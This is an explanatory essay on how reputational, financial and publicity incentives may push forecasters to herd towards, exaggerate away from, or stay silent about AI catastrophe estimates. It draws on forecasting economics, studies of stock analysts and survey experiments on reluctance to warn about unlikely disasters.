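# How incentives affect what AI forecasters report about risk

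## What is an unpopular risk estimate, and what can a forecaster gain or lose by publishing one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause a specified harm by a specified date, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters all publish such estimates. The best-known kind is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

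Most forecasters find out fairly soon how accurate they were. If a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain every day for a year, anyone can count the wet days. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction within a decade this way, but colleagues, employers, funders and the press respond to it immediately. Their response can help or hurt the forecaster's career, which gives the forecaster reasons to care about how people receive the number as well as whether it is right. Those reasons might push published estimates up or down, or have no effect.

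### How far the published numbers spread

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, put his p(doom) below 1% in 2023. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, put his at 99% in 2024. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the pair to show how widely prominent researchers disagree. Many estimates fall between these two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, said 70% in 2023, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of dated quotations on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the technology. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really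 a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Part of this spread exists only because the speakers are estimating different events. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years. A journalist could honestly report either as his p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, often gives 10–20%. TechSpot quotes him giving that range for an AI takeover, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives it as his estimate of human extinction.

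Coverage can also misstate a forecast's dates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which makes his claim much stronger. She objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Hinton partly agrees with her. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says anyone who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess.

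These risk estimates are still meaningful, but two people disagree about one only if they have the same harm and deadline in mind. Likewise, an estimate can be called unpopular only if the people who reject it are judging the same harm and deadline.

### Unpopular with whom?

A risk estimate is unpopular when it is well above or well below what the forecaster's own professional group believes. An estimate of 10% will look alarmist in a university department where most colleagues would say 1%, and complacent in a safety organisation where most would say 50%. Kokotajlo, in the same 2023 remark, called people who put the chance of doom below about 20% "very unreasonable". Other groups may object to giving any number at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim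 must be open to disproof, and that claims that can't be disproved are close to religious arguments.

Field's survey gives a rough measure of how much the groups differ. He asked AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, but its size is less certain. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from about a tenth of them, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since their averages on all nine of his statements are whole sevenths. The question also didn't ask for a probability. Still, a researcher who moved from an industry laboratory to that fellowship could easily have gone from holding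 a popular view to holding an unpopular one without changing her mind.

Overall figures for "AI researchers" can hide how unpopular an estimate is among a forecaster's own colleagues. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey in which the middle half of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%. A forecaster who says 10% is in the middle of that distribution, but the colleagues who review her papers and approve her contract may all be at one end of it.

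### Where an incentive can act

An incentive can lead a forecaster to withhold an estimate, shift it away from what they believe, or change how they word it. It can also affect which forecasters are selected. These effects leave different evidence, so a method that detects one can easily miss another.

Silence means publishing no estimate. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he wanted to be free to speak about the dangers of AI "without considering how it might impact the company", as Fortune (2023) put it. An employee in his earlier position had a reason to keep quiet even without instructions from management. A silent forecaster still has an estimate, so an anonymous questionnaire might reveal it.

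A forecaster shades her estimate when she publishes a number different from the one she believes. Suppose she believes 40% and most of her group say 10%. If she publishes 25%, she is herding, or shading towards the consensus. If she publishes 60%, she is exaggerating, or shading away from it. A remark Hinton made on video in 2024 is harder to classify. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that 10–20% was a plausible figure once he took into account the opinions of everyone he knew. He may have been herding, but he may equally have been sensible, since a forecaster who respects her colleagues should move some way towards them, and the number she reaches is then her honest belief. He was herding if he would bet at 50% in private rather than at 15%, but we can't tell from his remark which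 he would choose.

A forecaster can also keep the same estimate but choose how to word it. Asked in 2023 for his p(doom), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, accepted the interviewer's range of more than 10% and less than 90%. Most listeners have no reason to object to a range that wide, because it includes both high and low estimates, though it may also be exactly what Leike believed. Forecasters can also choose which event to describe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which commits him to less than a forecast of extinction would.

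Selection, meaning who enters a field and who stays, can change a group's average estimate even if everyone reports honestly. If nine members of a ten-person team put the risk from AI at 5% and one puts it at 50%, their average is 9.5%. If the worried member resigns, the average drops to 5%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Hiring can raise the average at a safety organisation, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom apply for jobs reducing it. Anonymous surveys of the group don't correct for this, because they don't include people who left or never joined.

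### What is at stake, and who controls it

Different audiences hold different rewards, and the same number can please one of them and annoy another.

| What is at stake | Who controls it | How an unpopular estimate can cost or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Standing among peers | Colleagues, reviewers, conference organisers | Ridicule or exclusion now; credit later for having dissented early |
| Job | Employer | Friction with managers, or a role built around the concern |
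| Funding | Grant-makers, donors, investors | Loss of a funder who disagrees, or support from one who shares the worry |
| Equity (shares or options in the employer) | The employer, and buyers of its shares | Alarm may lower the price, or advertise how powerful the product is |
| Attention | Journalists, readers, users of social media | Numbers far from the middle make better headlines |
| Prizes for accuracy | Organisers of forecasting tournaments | A payment if the forecast scores well, once the question has an answer |

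Accuracy prizes are the only entry in the table that depends on being right. They use scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a stated probability against what happened. The other entries depend on how people react to the estimate. Forecasters can lose standing with their peers for an estimate that is much higher or lower than their peers' own. Field notes that online arguments about AI risk have become tribal, with "doomer" used as an insult, while Kokotajlo's "very unreasonable" shows how people who are worried about AI can react to a low estimate.

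Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Winnerman (2026) says in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, an opinion newsletter and so not the strongest source, that Coxon gave up stock options shortly before a possible public offering. We can only guess whether the attention he gained or the equity he gave up mattered more to him, and neither is strong evidence of whether he was right.

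People can disagree even about the direction of a financial incentive. When Hubinger backed Coxon, two groups of readers were sure that money had something to do with the risk estimate. One group thought his post was a communications blunder that would hurt Anthropic before its share sale, and the other thought it was deliberate "fear marketing" that would help the company.

### Private belief and public statement

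Preference falsification means publicly saying something other than what one privately believes, because of social pressure. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987, in an article on how widely disliked policies can look popular when people hide their opinions. Strictly, someone who understates a probability is hiding a belief rather than a preference, which Kuran called knowledge falsification. He expected the two to occur together, since a person who conceals a preference usually has to conceal the reasons for it too. Writers often use "preference falsification" for both, and it is used that way here.

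A forecaster who expects ridicule will hold back just as much if that expectation is wrong. If many people make this mistake at once, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view that they wrongly think is rare. This can sustain itself, because members keep quiet about a view that seems rare, and their silence makes it seem rare.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that something like this holds back talk of AI danger. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.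 Soares also reports that members of Congress praised his book privately but would not endorse it publicly.

These are anecdotes from an advocate who was promoting a book, and he could not share all the details. He also relays a more serious objection, that politicians may say what they think their supporters want to hear. An official at a dinner with people who fear AI has a reason to sound afraid, so the private remark is no more certain to be sincere than the public silence.

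A better way to look for pluralistic ignorance is to ask people what they think and what they expect everyone else to say. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. On average, respondents guessed that 53% wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring sciences, when 82% did. They also underestimated, by 19 points, the 67% share who thought most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value. Their biggest error was to overestimate how many believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. The average guess was 47%, but only 17% believed it.

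So researchers can badly misread their own profession, but the survey offers little evidence that they do so about advanced AI. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-like ability, should be a priority for the field. Their guesses about their colleagues were split in much the same way, so they knew that they were divided. The survey dates from mid-2022 and did not ask for probabilities of disaster, so it cannot show whether researchers misjudge each other's p(doom). Only about 5% of those eligible responded, and the sample leaned heavily towards the United States, so part of each gap between guesses and actual answers may come from who answered rather than from mistaken guesses.

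### Motive, distortion and truth

Arguments about incentives often fail to distinguish three questions that need separate evidence: whether a forecaster has a motive to distort an estimate, whether the published estimate is distorted, and how large the risk actually is.

Showing that a forecaster stands to gain or lose is enough to establish a motive. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who build or fund the systems in question. The mark is useful, but it does not show whether any of them changed a number. Many people with shares in a company say what they think about it, and a forecaster whose employer wants a low number and whose friends want a high one may still report an honest estimate.

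Showing that a forecaster distorted an estimate requires evidence of what the forecaster believed. The clearest evidence would be two conflicting statements by one person, about the same harm and the same date, made to different audiences. Researchers can get similar evidence by randomly assigning comparable forecasters to different rewards and checking whether their answers diverge. Coxon alleges that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The private statements would be strong evidence if they could be compared with the public ones. Without them, the allegation rests on the word of one former employee, who was in a position to hear such things but had also just fallen out with the people he describes.

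Because one outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong, readers have to judge an estimate by the evidence for it. Proof that a forecaster distorted her estimate doesn't show which number the evidence best supports. Suppose she believes 30% and publishes 10% to please her employer. She has misled her readers, but the published number is still better than her private one if the evidence supports 5%, and worse if it supports 50%. To find out which is better, readers have to look at the arguments about AI, and her reasons for changing the number don't help them assess those arguments.

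## When does concern for reputation push a forecast towards the consensus, and when away from it?

Economists who study professional forecasters have shown that concern for reputation can give a forecaster reason to depart from her best guess, even though that guess is the number most likely to land near the truth. She can gain by moving towards the consensus if her audience uses the forecast to judge how good her information is, and by moving away from it if she is competing to be the single most accurate forecaster.

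### Being wrong in company

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave an early account of herding in 1990. They imagined two managers who decide in turn whether to invest, and who care only about how able their superior thinks they are. Able managers tend to notice the same real evidence, while poor ones react to unrelated noise, so the superior takes agreement as a sign that both are able. If the second manager copies the first and the investment fails, the superior can blame bad luck that would have fooled anyone competent, but if she goes her own way and fails alone, she looks incompetent. She therefore copies the first manager even when her own information favours the opposite decision.

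The superior then learns nothing from her decision about what she knew. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, add that later theorists obtained the same herding without assuming that able people see the same evidence. The argument transfers easily to AI. A researcher who dismissed a danger along with her whole department can share the blame if an accident follows, but one who raised a false alarm has to answer for it alone.

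### When the audience believes the forecaster is honest

Herding doesn't require anyone to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, all the forecasters publish at the same moment, and nobody sees anyone else's number first. They start with the same public expectation about some unknown quantity, known as the prior. Each of them also has a private signal, which is a noisy clue of her own. An honest forecast is an average of the two that gives more weight to whichever is more precise, where precision means one divided by the variance. If the prior has mean μ and precision ν, and the signal is s with precision τ, then

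honest forecast = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν).

Suppose the consensus is that AI will reach some agreed milestone in 2040, and a forecaster's private research points to 2030. If the consensus and her research are equally precise, she gives each half the weight, and her honest forecast is 2035.

Her audience will eventually see when the milestone arrives, and will then judge the quality of her private information rather than the number she published. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this reputational cheap talk, because the forecast affects her only through what people infer from it. Anyone can look up the consensus, so an employer who wants to know what she adds has to remove the consensus from her forecast.

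If the audience believes she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 2035 that her signal was 2030. She expects the milestone in 2035, so she expects that signal to look five years too early. She would rather they infer a signal of 2035. She therefore has to publish what an honest forecaster with that signal would, which is halfway between 2035 and 2040, or 2037.5. Ottaviani and Sørensen's general formula gives the same answer. In it, the weight she puts on her signal is the square of the honest weight, so a quarter instead of a half.

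This improves her reputation but makes her forecast less accurate. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 10 years, so that few people would be surprised by any date between 2030 and 2050. Moving from 2035 to 2037.5 raises the expected squared error of her published forecast from 50 to about 56, but it lowers the expected squared error of the signal that her audience attributes to her, from 75 to 50.

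The incentive disappears if the audience commits in advance to grading the published number by its distance from the outcome, because 2035 is then her best answer. It also disappears if there is no public information or if her signal is perfect.

### When the audience expects shading

Saying 2037.5 helps her only while people believe it is her honest forecast. An audience that knows she shades her forecast can work back from 2037.5 to her signal of 2030, and she again looks five years off. She could shade further, to 2038.75, but the audience could learn that rule too. Each round halves the gap between her forecast and 2040, and she is never content to let people recover her exact signal.

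So only vague forecasts are stable. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out (a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do), the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below the consensus. A forecaster whose signal was 2030 and one whose signal was 2015 would both say "before 2040", although their honest forecasts would be 2035 and 2027.5. With the same 10-year standard deviation, the audience would treat that message as a forecast of about 2034.4.

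This message isn't shaded, since 2034.4 is the average of what honest forecasters with early signals would have said. But it is too imprecise for the audience to tell a mild dissenter from an extreme one. Jan Leike's p(doom) range of 10% to 90% is similarly imprecise, whatever his reason for giving it.

A forecaster may still publish shaded numbers if some of her audience is naive, or if she has other reasons to care about the published figure. The argument so far assumes that she knows no more than her audience about how good her signals usually are. If she knows they are excellent, the direction of the shading can reverse. Forecasters with good signals rely less on the consensus, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from it, and she can advertise her ability by moving even further away. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters who don't know their own ability have a reason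 to be conservative, and that those who know it well enough have a reason to exaggerate.

### A contest with one winner

Newspapers and magazines often run forecasting competitions and write about the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen model these as a contest among a very large number of forecasters. The closest forecast wins the prize, and tied winners share it. A forecaster's expected gain therefore depends on her chance of being right, divided by the number of rivals who would be right with her.

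If the rivals of the forecaster whose honest answer is 2035 are all honest, their forecasts will cluster around 2040, because they all give some weight to the consensus. If the milestone arrives in 2040, many of them will have predicted it. If it arrives in 2030, very few will have, since even rivals with accurate signals will have averaged them with the consensus and given a later date.

Moving slightly earlier than 2035 barely reduces her chance of being right, because her probability curve peaks at 2035 and is flat there. But it immediately reduces the number of people she would have to share with. In this example, her best reply to honest rivals is to publish her raw signal, 2030, ignoring the consensus.

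Her rivals can reason the same way. Once they all exaggerate, the early dates become more crowded and there is less to gain from publishing one. The forecasters settle on a rule that puts about 62% of the weight on the private signal instead of 50%, and she publishes roughly 2033.8. Unlike the shading in the reputational model, this distortion persists when everyone understands it, because the prize depends directly on the published number. Readers who know the rule can still work out what she believed from what she published.

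This contest ranks forecasts of a single quantity, such as a date. Prizes for stated probabilities create the same problem, but in a form that depends on the scoring rule.

### Reputation and competition together

Most forecasters face both pressures. A bank economist, for example, wants clients to think she is well informed, but would also like to be named forecaster of the year. Marinovic and colleagues combined the two models by multiplying a reputational payoff by a contest payoff, with an adjustable weight on each. As the weight on reputation grows, forecasters lean more on the consensus. Above a certain weight, they can no longer credibly reveal their signals, and their forecasts become vague, as in the purely reputational case.

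Their formula gives the following results for the forecaster with a signal of 2030 and a consensus of 2040.

| Strength of reputational concern relative to competition, as a share of that limit | Weight on her private signal | Year she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (contest only) | 62% | 2033.8 |
| 25% | 50% | 2035 (honest) |
| 50% | 37% | 2036.3 |
| 75% | 21% | 2037.9 |
| Just below 100% | Close to 0% | Just before 2040 |

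The forecaster publishes her true belief at only one point on this scale, where the two pressures cancel exactly. Marinovic and colleagues call this a knife-edge case. It can occur even when both pressures are strong, but only by coincidence.

### What economic forecasters do

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) model forecasters who have the same information and beliefs but publish different numbers, because the publicity for a correct forecast is worth more when fewer people share it. If forecasters care only about publicity, the share of them who predict each outcome matches the probability they all assign to it. For example, if they all agree that there is a 20% chance of 3% growth, a fifth of them will predict 3% growth. A reader who saw only the published numbers would think the forecasters disagreed. If publicity does draw forecasters away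 from the consensus, those who need publicity most should deviate the most.

Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth, which 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have a service to sell, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by only 0.37 points. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it, so the independents weren't especially optimistic or pessimistic.

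Straying from the consensus also seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. Among the 38 organisations with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first decade, but none of those four did so in the second. That alone doesn't prove that anyone was shading their forecasts, because averaging many honest forecasts also cancels out individual mistakes. The gap between employers doesn't prove it either, because people with unusual views may be more likely to set up on their own, and a small consultancy may use different methods from a car manufacturer. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for strategic behaviour is indirect.

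Age and standing also seem to matter. In a 2002 study, Owen Lamont found that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that younger forecasters are cautious because they know little about their own ability, while older ones exaggerate because they are more confident of theirs. If the older forecasters had been bold only because they knew more, their forecasts should have been more accurate. But overconfidence that grows with seniority would produce the same pattern, and so would a desire for publicity. Lamont also found that forecasters whose firms carried their names tended to make unconventional forecasts.

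Researchers can test for exaggeration more directly by comparing forecasts with outcomes. An honest forecaster's errors can't be predicted from her forecast. If forecasts above the consensus usually turn out too high, and those below it too low, the forecasters were exaggerating. If forecasts above the consensus usually turn out too low, the forecasters were herding.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated their combined model from the relationship between outcomes and 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. By their estimate, forecasters put about 27% of the weight on their private information, whereas honest forecasters with the same information would have put 13% on it. The data were consistent with forecasters caring only about the contest, not about reputation.

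That estimate makes the strong assumptions that all the forecasters start from the same prior and that each year is independent of the last. If forecasters began with different views of the economy, the method would count some of their honest disagreement as exaggeration. It would also count sincere overconfidence as strategic exaggeration, since a forecaster who overestimates the accuracy of her signal will give it too much weight without intending to mislead.

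Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied a related test to forecasts of American output growth and inflation. Under this test, an honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whichever side of the consensus it is on. He found that forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences from the consensus at every horizon except the shortest, where they tended to herd. If he is right, the same people can herd or exaggerate depending on how soon the outcome will be known.

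### Does anonymity make forecasters honest?

If reputation distorts forecasts, forecasters should report different forecasts when their names are hidden. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes individual forecasts from its Survey of Professional Forecasters under code numbers, because the survey's organisers hoped that participants would then feel free to take extreme positions they believed in.

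Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in this anonymous survey than in one that printed names. Forecasters in the named survey appear to have been exaggerating already, and their forecasts would have moved closer together if they had become honest. The wider spread therefore doesn't necessarily show that anonymity frees people from pressure to conform. Marinovic and colleagues suspect that there may be more exaggeration in the anonymous survey, though they say the comparison needs closer study.

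According to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication. Changing them takes effort, and a forecaster may worry that the organisers would notice if her survey and published figures differed. Anonymity removes some of the reward for shading a forecast, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to work out a separate honest one.

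### What happens to stock analysts who stand out

Data on stock analysts, unlike surveys of economists, show who lost their jobs. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to be dismissed for inaccurate forecasts of company profits. They were also more likely to be dismissed for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

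This is good evidence that an incentive to conform existed. Hong and colleagues also found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they were responding to that incentive. But their caution could also have been honest. An inexperienced analyst probably has weaker private information, and an honest forecast gives weaker information less weight, so she would stay near the consensus even if she could not be fired.

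Some employers care about the direction of a forecast as well as its distance from the consensus. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, but that optimistic analysts also did better than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when an analyst covered shares that her own employer was helping to sell. The reputational and contest models don't explain this, because they predict no general bias towards good or bad news. Marinovic and colleagues had to add a separate reward for optimism to reproduce it.

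Yet when researchers compare analysts' profit forecasts with outcomes, analysts as a group don't appear to herd. Eric Zitzewitz in 2001 and other researchers later refined the test based on forecast errors to allow for public information and for shocks that affect every forecaster at once. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the results clear evidence that analysts exaggerate.

By contrast, evidence from buy and sell recommendations suggests that analysts herd. *Analysts Might Herd, but Don't Trample Investors* (Emory Business, 2011) describes a study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim of recommendations for 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. Share prices moved more when an analyst went against the consensus than when she moved towards it. That makes sense if investors think analysts usually herd, because they would then assume that an analyst who resists the pressure to conform has a strong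 reason. Herding may therefore do investors less harm than expected, since they discount a recommendation that merely agrees with the others.

Cohn and Juergens (2014) tried to separate analysts' influence on one another's earnings forecasts from the effect of news that reached all of them at once. They estimated that when an analyst issued a new forecast, another analyst moved hers towards it by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for every cent of difference between them. Analysts with better reputations had more influence, but the results didn't support the idea that career concerns made analysts herd or exaggerate their differences. An analyst who moves towards a respected colleague may simply be learning from her, as Geoffrey Hinton may have been learning from his colleagues.

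### Why the findings conflict

Some of these results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Zitzewitz compared analysts with an honest benchmark. If honest analysts would put 20% of the weight on their private information, but inexperienced analysts put 25% on it and experienced ones 40%, then both groups exaggerate, even though the inexperienced analysts look timid compared with the experienced ones.

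Other disagreements arise because people judge herding by how tightly forecasts cluster. Forecasters who know little beyond the public facts will make similar forecasts even when they report honestly. Their forecasts will also vary less from year to year than the economy does, because they won't predict shocks they can't foresee. Honest economists with poor information would therefore miss the same recessions, though critics often call this herding.

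Incentives also differ between settings, so we shouldn't expect concern for reputation to push every forecaster in the same direction. A junior analyst whose manager can dismiss her is closer to the reputational model, and an independent consultant hoping for a magazine profile is closer to the contest. The direction may also depend on what they publish, since a recommendation to buy or sell is much coarser than a forecast of profits to the nearest cent.

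Even after these allowances, studies disagree about when herding is strongest. Clements found it only at the shortest horizon, while Marinovic and colleagues cite a study of analysts that found more herding at longer horizons, where there is more uncertainty. Some of the exaggeration that researchers have attributed to strategy among professionals may also come from a habit of overreacting to news. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much when news arrives, and that people who don't describe themselves as professional forecasters do the same, although they have less of a forecasting reputation to protect.

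The evidence is strongest that junior analysts faced a penalty for standing out, and that many published forecasts of growth and profits were further from the consensus than the forecasters' information justified. It is much less certain that reputation or publicity caused this distance, because almost none of these studies could observe what the forecasters privately believed.

### What carries over to AI

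All of these forecasters knew that their audience would be able to compare the forecast with the result, once the government published a growth figure or the company reported its profits. Some AI forecasts can be checked in the same way. If the milestone in the example arrives in 2031, people will know that the forecaster's early signal was good, and her reasons for saying 2037.5 or 2033.8 apply much as they would to an economist.

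Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction in this way. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report the prior. In the example, the forecaster would say 2040 and ignore the private research. The prospect of a visible outcome gives a cautious forecaster some reason to move away from the consensus, so the pressure to conform is stronger without it.

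That conclusion again assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. In an earlier model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, the audience never sees the outcome, but the person being judged knows her own ability and exaggerates to show it off. So when the audience can't see the outcome, which way AI risk estimates lean depends partly on whether forecasters know their own ability.

Extreme forecasts can attract attention even when there is no result to compare them with, which a contest for accuracy requires. Laster and colleagues describe the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files in which journalists used to keep telephone numbers. A journalist who wants a range of opinion calls a known optimist and a known pessimist, and keeps calling them whether or not they turn out to be right. Laster and colleagues didn't test the idea, but it fits AI risk better than their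 own model does, because a forecaster can get publicity as soon as she publishes.

In the models, everyone also starts from the same consensus. AI researchers don't, so two who hold identical beliefs and equally want to fit in could shift their reported estimates in opposite directions if one worked in a safety organisation and the other in a university department.

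## Are researchers reluctant to warn about disasters they think unlikely?

Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance that a new virus will emerge within three years and kill two million people, and that a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the deaths. On average, the programme would save 100,000 lives at $100,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of public safety spending in rich countries, so she has a good case for warning people. But if her estimate is right, there is a 95% chance that no such virus will appear and she will seem to have frightened the public and wasted $10 billion.

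Giving more warnings wouldn't quickly solve her problem. If she gave thirteen about unrelated dangers, each with an accurate 5% estimate, there would still be about a 51% chance that none came true.

A researcher who thought a disaster had a 5% chance of happening, and who cared only about her reputation, would weigh the blame for a false alarm against what she would gain from having warned if the disaster happened. That gain is the credit for warning plus the blame she would avoid for keeping quiet. Because a false alarm is 19 times as likely as the disaster, she would warn only if the gain were more than 19 times as large as the blame for a false alarm. For human extinction, the gain is close to zero because nobody would be left to praise or blame her.

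The pressure to stay silent about an unlikely disaster is different from the pressure to agree with colleagues. Even if a researcher and all her colleagues privately put the chance of a disaster at 5%, each of them would still have a reason to say nothing.

### What people say they would do

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues looked for this reluctance in *Crying wolf* (2024), which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, they asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts when there was a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions, and a vaccine would cost $10 billion. They told half the participants that their names would be public if they warned society, and promised the other half anonymity. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, and the anonymous group at 5.25. The named group were also more worried about blame,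 at 4.12 against 2.90.

People were less willing to warn under their own names, but the named group still leaned towards warning, with an average score above the midpoint of the scale.

Caviola and colleagues tested whether unlikely risks are especially awkward to warn about by asking 539 Americans to imagine they were about to warn the public of a storm. The storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people for some participants and a 99% chance of killing one million for others, so the expected deaths were almost equal (1,000,000 and 990,000). The researchers asked how willing participants would be to give up a quarter of their monthly income to make the warning anonymous. Those with the unlikely storm were more willing, with an average rating of 3.67 against 3.24, and feared blame more, at 4.39 against 3.65.

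In a Mandarin version of the study, the 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they were warning about. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist country may care more about what others think of them. Fear of official punishment could also explain the difference.

Elected officials showed a similar but weak preference. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They averaged 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one on a five-point scale, where higher scores appear to favor signing the article. Both averages may be high because most politicians want voters to know who they are.

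In the study most directly relevant to AI, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined spending the next five years warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. One was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but only moderately severe. The researchers were more worried about being criticised for warning about the unlikely risk (3.56) than the likely one (2.96).

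### What the experiments leave open

The researchers' answers are good evidence that they expect a penalty for warning about improbable disasters, but not that any of them has kept quiet. The question was how much criticism would worry them, and people often do things that worry them. The other studies asked what people would do in imaginary situations, where neither the blame nor the quarter of a month's income was real. A scientist whose income was really at risk might be more cautious than these answers suggest, or might feel a stronger duty to speak if lives were at risk too.

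Another weakness of the comparisons between likely and unlikely risks is that the unlikely storm was also a hundred times as deadly. Participants may have wanted anonymity because they were uncomfortable announcing 100 million deaths, whatever the odds. A third storm, with a 1% chance of killing one million people, would have helped separate the two explanations.

In May 2026, Caviola's website still listed the 2024 paper without a journal, but Caviola and colleagues have released their data, materials and advance analysis plans for others to check.

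### Going first

People said they were much more likely to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, because they wouldn't be the only ones to take the blame. The first person to speak therefore risks the most blame, and makes it safer for everyone else to speak. Caviola and colleagues simulated what happens when people differ in how likely they think the disaster is. Those who think it very likely speak first, and their warnings can start a cascade of warnings from more hesitant colleagues.

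Small differences can decide whether a cascade happens. Suppose that one of ten worried researchers will speak regardless, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the researcher who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first researcher ever speaks, even though the other eight are as willing as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while an almost identical crowd doesn't. The number of public warnings is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers are worried.

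Caviola and colleagues suggest that Geoffrey Hinton and others have made it easier for people to warn about AI. That is plausible, but AI also improved quickly after Hinton spoke out, which would have led to more warnings anyway.

Reluctance to warn could raise the average published estimate above the average belief. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI disaster at 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The one at 1% can safely publish a reassurance, and the one at 60% expects to be proved right. The other three each see at least a 90% chance that a warning would make them look foolish, so they say nothing. The published average is then 30.5%, although the average belief is 16.2%. The public would also think that researchers were either relaxed or terrified, when most were neither. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI.

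### Judging a warning by what happened

The people in these experiments were right to expect blame. Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought a decision to warn was less justifiable if the disaster hadn't happened than if it had. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known when it was made. Judges and lawyers showed it too, although their work often requires them to assess whether someone acted reasonably on the information available at the time.

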